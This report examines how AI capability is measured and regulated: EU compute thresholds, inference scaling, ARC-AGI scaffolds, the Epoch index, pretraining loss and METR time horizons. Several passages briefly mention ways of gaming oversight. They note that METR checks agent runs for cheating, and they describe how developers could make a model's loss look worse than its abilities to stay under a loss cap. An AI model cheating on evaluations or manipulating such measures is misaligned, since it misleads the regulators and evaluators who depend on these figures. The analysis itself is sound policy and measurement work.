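A gap remains when another company does the fine-tuning. The guidelines normally treat that company as responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could add 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the 100-billion-parameter model, bringing the combined total to 1.15 × 10²⁵, without reaching the 3 × 10²⁴ that would make it responsible. The original developer isn't responsible for the change either. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the threshold, and described the rule as forward-looking.

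Unlike these routes, inference scaling requires no additional training compute, so regulators cannot close it by counting training more thoroughly.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, which doesn't require it to predict capability precisely. Even Ansari, who thinks the link between training compute and capability has broken down at the frontier, considers it useful for that.

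The EU Act lets the Commission depart from the compute threshold in both directions. A developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, citing evidence such as benchmark results, expected tool use and the model's architecture. It must meet the obligations while the Commission considers the argument, and its safety measures are not grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

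These corrections work better above the threshold than below it. A developer above the threshold has to notify the Commission and bears the burden of proof. A model below it can still legally belong in the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, but the guidelines list only compute-based triggers for notification, so the Commission or its scientists would have to notice the model themselves. Inference scaling makes this harder because a model's capabilities depend on how much computation and what scaffold a later user gives it.

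The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the figure or add benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. So far, most of the public pressure has been for a higher figure. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote in July that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it.

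The purpose of the threshold determines whether it should rise or fall. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year, or about 6 to 90 over two and a half years. Performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023 might therefore have taken between 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ by mid-2026. If lawmakers wanted to cover every model as capable as the best of 2023, they would need to lower the threshold. But the Act's standard for comparison is the most advanced models available, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time, which favours a higher threshold.

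A higher threshold would worsen the problem Ord describes. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would no longer be flagged automatically. By Ord's rule of thumb, that model would need about 27 times its usual inference compute to perform like a model at the new threshold.

Early in 2026, the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It planned to consider recalibrating the threshold first, as American officials had with MTOPS. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update as of April. In September, two years after o1 appeared,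 Ansari listed 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold in force.

The Commission can act alone, so legal obstacles don't explain this delay. It may have wanted to give companies stable rules, or had other work to finish first. The Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in May 2026, but to deal with other problems, such as missing technical standards. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

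### Proposals to govern inference

Ord suggests a second tier as a possible fix. Regulators could cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model above perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP that was trained to benefit from long reasoning. He admits that this is more complicated and makes the boundary less clear. Since long reasoning is now a standard feature of leading models, the second condition might also exclude very few of them, making the rule close to a plain threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

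Counting inference directly has a different problem. A threshold on training compute identifies a dangerous model, but one that includes inference also depends on how people use the model, so the same model could fall below it for one customer and above it for another. Adding up all customers' inference would mostly measure the model's popularity. After producing 45 trillion tokens, the 100-billion-parameter model would have used as much compute on inference as on training, whether customers used those tokens for recipes or cyberattacks.

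Regulators could instead make cloud companies check who their customers are and keep records of heavy use. Ansari reviews such proposals and finds them easier to apply to training than to inference, because a company that trains a large model is a big, identifiable customer with a long-running job. Inference reaches providers as many small requests, many of them from software. An attacker can spread requests across many accounts, and inspecting each one would intrude on users' privacy. People who run a downloadable model on their own hardware may not use a cloud company at all.

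Ansari assesses twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. For fifteen of them, a major provider already uses the basic technology commercially, though this does not show that a regulator could rely on it. Ansari rates none as adequate against a technically strong state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can remove restrictions built into a model, though controls outside it may survive. The ratings involve a fair amount of judgement, and a second rater who checked seven of the twenty agreed exactly on five.

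A regulator could also test capabilities directly and use training compute only to choose which models to test. It would then have to decide how much inference compute to allow in the test. A test with a low limit could miss what an attacker with more money could achieve. A high limit makes testing expensive, and users may still exceed it later.

### Whether the thresholds have misclassified a model

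Ord's example of a system that a compute threshold might miss is OpenAI's deep research, which is based on o3, searches the web and writes reports. He thought it might well outperform a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while technically remaining below that threshold. The 10²⁶ figure came from the American executive order, which President Trump had revoked about two weeks before OpenAI launched deep research. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so the example doesn't show that EU law would have missed the system.

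A better candidate is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek reported scores close to o1's on several tests of mathematics and programming. It built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that training, a third of the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning added to this, but it would have needed about twice as much computation as the original training to bring R1 over the threshold.

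R1 still isn't a clear case of misclassification. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply only that August, so the Commission did not have to classify R1 when it was released. Good scores in mathematics and programming also don't establish that a model matched the most advanced ones overall. Efficient training may account for much of the result, in which case R1 is evidence that training compute was becoming a worse proxy for capability, but not that inference alone was responsible.

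The threshold may also cover too many models. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires a model to match the most advanced ones, and it is unlikely that all of these models matched the most advanced of 2026. Developers can contest the classification, so wrongly including a model would mean paperwork and delay for them, while an overlooked model could reach the public without the required safety work.

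Outsiders can rarely check for either kind of error, because many leading developers don't publish their training compute. The European Commission's *Article 52* page reproduces the Act's requirement to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Such a list would show which models the Commission had placed in the tier, but not whether a developer had underestimated its compute.

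The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter objecting that the strictest obligations still depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify both compute use and evaluation results.

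## Fixed-question benchmarks after reasoning models and tools

A regulator who stopped relying on training compute would have to test what models can do, and the usual test is a fixed-question benchmark. An evaluator gives every model the same questions, marks the answers against a key and reports the percentage correct. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released in 2020, which has multiple-choice questions with four options each on law, genetics, astronomy and many other subjects.

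A model that guesses every answer will score about 25%. If it knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Corrected for guessing on four-option questions, these scores imply that the models could answer about 10%, 25% and 82% of the questions without guessing.

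Fixed-question benchmarks assume that a model answers once, without tools, and briefly enough for a program to mark. They also assume that a score means the same thing for a model as for a person. Someone who can answer 86% of exam questions in law, genetics and astronomy has usually learned a good deal that the exam doesn't cover, whereas a model may have learned mainly the kind of thing that appears in exams.

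Fixed-question benchmarks assumed that a model would give a single answer without using tools, which suited GPT-3. A reasoning model can try ten approaches before it answers, and an agent can write a program to check the result, so the same percentage score now reflects a different way of reaching the answers.

MMLU scores also approached the maximum, and later models improved little on GPT-4. The best result rose only from 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 the following year. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that knew everything would score only about 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, followed in early 2025, and the best score on it rose from 13.4% to 44.7% by April 2026. These percentages don't measure how much harder it is than MMLU, because scores on different tests have no common unit.

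*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, declared the design of such tests obsolete. They used text-only questions with easily marked answers, which human experts could solve within several hours and AI could not. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features. Its own collection of open mathematics problems drops the requirement that human experts can solve the questions. People have tried and failed to solve these problems, but a program can check their solutions.

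### ARC-AGI and the o3 result

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right. In the paper introducing the third version, Chollet (2026) describes the whole series as a test of how efficiently a system adapts to new tasks, without using language or outside knowledge.

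The premise behind the ARC-AGI benchmark was that language models did well by recalling and recombining what they had learned in training, and that making them larger would not teach them to work out an unfamiliar rule on the spot. Early scores supported this. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, while the best MMLU scores roughly doubled.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, broke the pattern in December 2024. On unpublished puzzles, it scored 75.7% when it sampled six answers per puzzle and 87.5% when it sampled 1,024, which took 172 times as much computation and cost an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle, so o3's cost was a poor guide to how long the skill would remain impractical.

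The 87.5% also came from a version of o3 that nobody could buy. OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium reasoning setting.

In March 2025 the organisers released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the format but used harder puzzles. This was recalibration, in the sense used for the diesel test, and it took only three months because the organisers had started work well before o3. The released version of o3 scored about 3%, but GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% that December. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* describes ARC-AGI-2 as almost saturated by the time ARC-AGI-3 arrived in March 2026.

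ARC-AGI-3 was closer to a reclassification, because it replaced the puzzles with 135 small games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, guess the goal and plan, and they are scored on whether they finish and how few actions they take. Chollet reported that people could solve all of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards, scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

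### One model under two scaffolds

Those scores lasted only months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, gives one model's results under two scaffolds and six levels of reasoning effort. Under the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other scaffold, the "provider adapter", uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. The figures below are for ARC Prize's semi-private games.

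| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold: score | Cost | Provider adapter: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

At the low reasoning setting, changing the scaffold raised the score by 80 points. The reasoning setting made almost no difference under the adapter but a large one under the standard scaffold, where more reasoning usually helped, although the model scored twice as high with none as with a little. The best run under the standard scaffold was also the cheapest, perhaps because a model that thinks longer about each move needs fewer moves. An evaluator who tested only the low setting under the standard scaffold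 would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9%.

ARC Prize now reports results from both scaffolds because it thinks they measure different things. The standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons between companies fairer. ARC Prize also believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games this way. However, the standard scaffold is a strange basis for comparing models with people, because people don't forget every thought they haven't written down while playing a game. The adapter is closer to what a customer can use.

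Lambert reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in one environment with a hand-built scaffold. The near-perfect score is also harder to dismiss than that result, because the adapter relies on general features for managing long conversations. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another scaffold, Tycho, that scored 100% in July 2026 for $2,986, but it played the public demonstration games, which any developer can study in advance.

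ARC Prize also let Astra run code in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and for predicting patrol movements. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its software.

### Whether ARC-AGI misled assessors

ARC-AGI showed the arrival of reasoning models much more clearly than MMLU did. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 differed by 1.5 points on MMLU, which left little room for improvement to show. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the best score by a general-purpose language model rose from about 5% to more than 75% in 2024. The earlier ARC-AGI scores fairly measured how well GPT-3 and GPT-4o handled the puzzles when they answered directly.

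But people who used those scores to predict what language models would never do were wrong. Defenders of the premise can argue that o3 confirms it, since OpenAI needed a new kind of training and a lot of inference compute to do what larger models had not. Critics can answer that o3 is still a language model. The scores can't settle this, because both sides expect the same numbers. For planning, the dispute matters less than the speed of the change, which five years of low scores gave no reason to expect.

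ARC-AGI-3 repeated the problem on a shorter timescale. El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, advises launching a benchmark when leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on it, so that it stays useful as they improve. El Filali and Bedar add that a test on which the best model starts at 80% is already obsolete. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started near the bottom of Press's range and still reached 99.9% within the year.

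The rise from 0.43% to 99.9% exaggerates how much the models themselves improved, because the second figure comes from a more generous scaffold. The 62.7% under the standard scaffold is a better comparison. Claude Opus 4.6's result with a hand-built scaffold also suggests that the models of early 2026 could do more than their scores of less than 1% implied. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from evaluators correcting an earlier underestimate.

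Before the launch, ARC Prize wrongly predicted that models would continue to need more actions than people, even in games they could solve. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison is demanding because the baseline excludes people who failed the level. ARC Prize had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated this after Astra's result. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

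### Leaked questions and exams that don't resemble work

Fixed questions can also make a model look better than it is. Once people discuss a benchmark online, its questions and answers may end up in the text that developers use to train new models. Suppose a fifth of the questions have leaked and a model has memorised their answers. If it can answer 60% of the others, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, and the score alone won't reveal the memorisation.

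Some MMLU questions are faulty, so a model that scored far above 93% would have to reproduce mistakes in the answer key, which it could hardly do unless it had seen the key. Few benchmarks have errors measured well enough to reveal leaks this way, so organisers mostly rely on keeping test material secret. ARC-AGI-3, for example, divides its games into public, semi-private and fully private sets. Secrecy makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from finding the kind of faulty tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

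The marking method can also inflate scores. El Filali and Bedar warn that comparing the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D may favour models that suit the format over those that reason well. They also describe tests that resemble no real task, such as one in which a patient tells the doctor that an elbow hurts and then asks for option C. Press suggests asking whether a system that solved the benchmark would make anyone more productive. A system that fixes bugs would, but one that sorts sentences into 19 kinds of sentiment probably wouldn't.

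Models with excellent exam scores still make mistakes that few people would expect. Epoch AI's staff laid out and numbered the pieces of some IKEA furniture, gave models the instructions and asked in which step each piece first appears. The best models scored around 40%. In May 2026, some models also advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Epoch AI compares such mistakes to human cognitive biases, finds them increasingly rare, and suspects that a model would catch many of them during a longer job.

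Having people judge a model's work as they already judge one another's may be a better test of whether it can do a job. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Epoch AI suggests extending this to conference papers, law reviews and short-story competitions. Human judging would avoid reducing the work to short answers, though judges are slow and expensive and can disagree.

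### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates that even good benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a single test can't be used to track progress for long. The main attempt to solve this problem is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index estimates a capability, C, for each model and a difficulty, D, for each benchmark. The expected score is

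score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. Each benchmark also has its own α, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

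In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a set of practice questions for an American mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a harder test. Its odds of a correct answer were therefore 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5, on the first test and 0.19/0.81, or about 0.23, on the second, a ratio of about 15. If α were the same for both tests, this ratio would hold for every model, which gives the following predictions.

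| Score on the harder test | Predicted score on the easier test |
|---|---|
| 19% | 78% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

A model that went from 50% to 90% on the harder test would gain only five points on the easier one. By then the easier test could hardly separate good models from better ones, but gains on the harder test could still raise the index.

The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130, just as 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147.06, GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.07 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at 158.55. The uncertainty is large compared with the gaps between successive models. GPT-5.2 Pro's range extends to 157.24 and overlaps with GPT-5.4 Pro's, which starts at 156.10, so the trend across many models is more reliable than the gap between two neighbours.

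*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations, including any that might come from AI automating AI research. More frequent releases can look like faster progress even if nothing else has changed, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which draws a straight line between successive record-holders. Its main conclusions about acceleration held in all four.

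The index did register the arrival of reasoning models. In late 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best scores had begun rising roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. The change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025.

The cause of that second break matters because the break might be a sign that AI had begun to speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's progress on AECI, a related index, had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought that AI probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic had begun large-scale reinforcement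 learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI. Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The index also carries over the faults of the tests it combines. Leaked questions raise a model's capability score, and a poor scaffold lowers it. Most of the tests have answers that are easy to check, and developers can train models on the same kinds of problem with reinforcement learning, so the doubling in 2024 may overstate how much faster models improved at other work. A single number can't show uneven skills. The index can place GPT-5.5 far above the models of 2024 without showing that the model scored 0.43% on games that people can solve.

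### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it needs no exam questions. Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token of a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator does the same for every token in a long text and calculates

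loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. A lower loss means better prediction. Another name for this loss is log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 2.8, so the model was about as unsure as someone choosing between three equally likely words.

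On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models (models that have had only pretraining), going back to GPT-3.5. It tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods draw on the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress at prediction is central to progress in AI. He wants developers to use loss in shared safety standards.

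Two days later METR fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Because loss is an average of logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token rises by about 17%. The earlier rate corresponds to a rise of about 2% a year.

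Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss, although they came almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and the best ARC-AGI score rose from about 5% to 90%. An assessor who tracked only pretraining loss would have concluded that little had changed.

Loss did not reflect the change because it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), he also wrote that large-scale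 reinforcement learning had greatly raised models' scores on the Epoch index while barely changing their loss.

### Why the index and the loss curve disagree

In 2026 the two measures disagreed the other way round.

| | Mid-to-late 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best models | Slope roughly doubled | No break |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Nearly flat | Began to fall about seven times faster |

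*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduces the METR Capability Index, which METR uses alongside its better-known measure of how long a task a model can complete. Like Epoch AI's index, the METR index shows no break in early 2026, according to Techkoll's report on a METR research note of 5 December.

The note's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, so a benchmark score depends on this skill as well as on the base model. OpenAI's models could have improved mainly by making better use of long reasoning from 2024 to 2025 and mainly through better pretraining in 2026, with their scores rising at a steady rate throughout.

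The break in the loss curve might also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years' worth of research all at once. Anthropic's curve fits this account fairly well. METR found that Anthropic's loss kept falling in the earlier years, when OpenAI's was nearly flat, and that it also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different texts, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

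Some of the break may come from the measurement. METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times as fast, depending on how it fits the trend, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If an old tokenizer splits a passage into 100 tokens and a new one splits it into 80, two models that predict the whole passage equally well could have losses per token of 0.5 and 0.625, and the newer one would look worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the curve may understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with what followed.

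Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. This may be because recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this explanation. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models on code, web text and other material, correcting for their tokenizers, and the choice of text made little difference to the results.

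Another possibility is that the acceleration was real but the indices could not show it. As the example with two mathematics tests shows, a large gain in capability can add very little to a score that is already high. An index can register such a gain only if it includes hard enough tests, and METR says that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The steady slope in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than the doubling in 2024 was of faster progress.

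The disagreement has practical consequences because Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits to loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would have the same gap as a legal threshold on training compute, since a developer could stay within it and still improve the model by other means. Ivanov estimated the size of this gap from the 19 models. Scores on the Epoch index rose 6.9 points a year among those with equally good base models, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. On that estimate, a cap on loss would slow progress by about half at most. The share of progress that would continue is uncertain, with a range of 35% to 75%, and Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply to the leading companies if a cap pushed them to put all their effort into other methods.

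Developers might also find ways to give a model a worse loss than its abilities would suggest. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite on any text that has one, however capable it is otherwise.

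## METR's time-horizon measure and the shortage of long tasks

METR's time horizon expresses an AI agent's ability in hours. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. By contrast, a pretraining loss or a score of 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index does not correspond to any particular piece of work.

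*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced METR's time-horizon measure in March 2025. At the time, models did well on exam questions but could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's. METR attributed this more to agents' trouble stringing many actions together than to a lack of the knowledge needed for any single step. If so, a test of longer tasks would show progress that a test of harder questions might miss.

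### From timed people to a curve

METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that need no background knowledge and can be scored by a program. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long, while an ordinary average would give five.

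METR then has an agent attempt each task, usually six to eight times, and checks for runs in which it cheated. To these results it fits a curve, which can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task and h is the horizon. The slope, b, sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

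Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the right-hand side is 1.2. The odds of success are e to the power of 1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

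The agent's 80% horizon is therefore about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about 70 seconds, but METR does not report 99% horizons. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because if 2% were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

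### Common misreadings

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon succeeds about half the time on four-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, had mixed results on another third, and always failed on the rest, where running it again would seldom help.

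An employer cannot give an agent with a four-hour time horizon all the work that takes people less than four hours. The people METR times have no prior knowledge of the project, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and someone still has to check the results. Horizons also vary by field. METR's follow-up research found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

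METR has also had to define what counts as one task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier problems can understand.

### Running short of tasks

The first suite had 170 tasks, and only 14 took people eight hours or more. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), frontier models could already complete many of the tasks by then, and METR was building longer ones. On 29 January 2026, it released version 1.1 of the suite, with 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer.

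This made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the rest. The first suite had fewer than half as many long tasks, and METR had human times for six of them.

The new suite also made progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look faster. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The table converts METR's doubling times into growth per year.

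| Task suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| First | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| First | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Both suites show growth speeding up, but the choice of starting year affects the result even more than the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

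Version 1.1 was a good test of the best models for only a few weeks. In mid-January, METR's Ajeya Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast was much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five. But the suite was nearly saturated, and the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, also describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

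On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Five months later, that model was still the latest point on the public chart. METR had not published horizons for several notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It generally attributes such gaps to limited capacity, since evaluating one model usually takes at least one or two weeks.

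### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

Kinniment and colleagues published the next revision on 20 November 2026, which included results on much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

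Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Two kinds of task are a small sample, and METR's staff, who design evaluations for a living, may be demanding judges of them. But choosing what to measure is a large part of research, so the failure is relevant to whether AI can take over AI research.

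Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation, since a program could score all of METR's older tasks. Kwa had noted in January that any such task could also be used for training. To avoid overestimating models, evaluators would have to write tasks more realistic than those developers train on, which is hard when developers have far more money.

### A better model with a shorter horizon

As models solved most of the suite, their horizons came to depend on how METR analysed the results. Until 3 March 2026, METR's curve-fitting program mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results fix the left side of the curve and the slope determines where it falls to 50%. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, a slope of 0.6 gives it a horizon of about 5 hours, and a slope of 0.5 gives it 6.8 hours.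 Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

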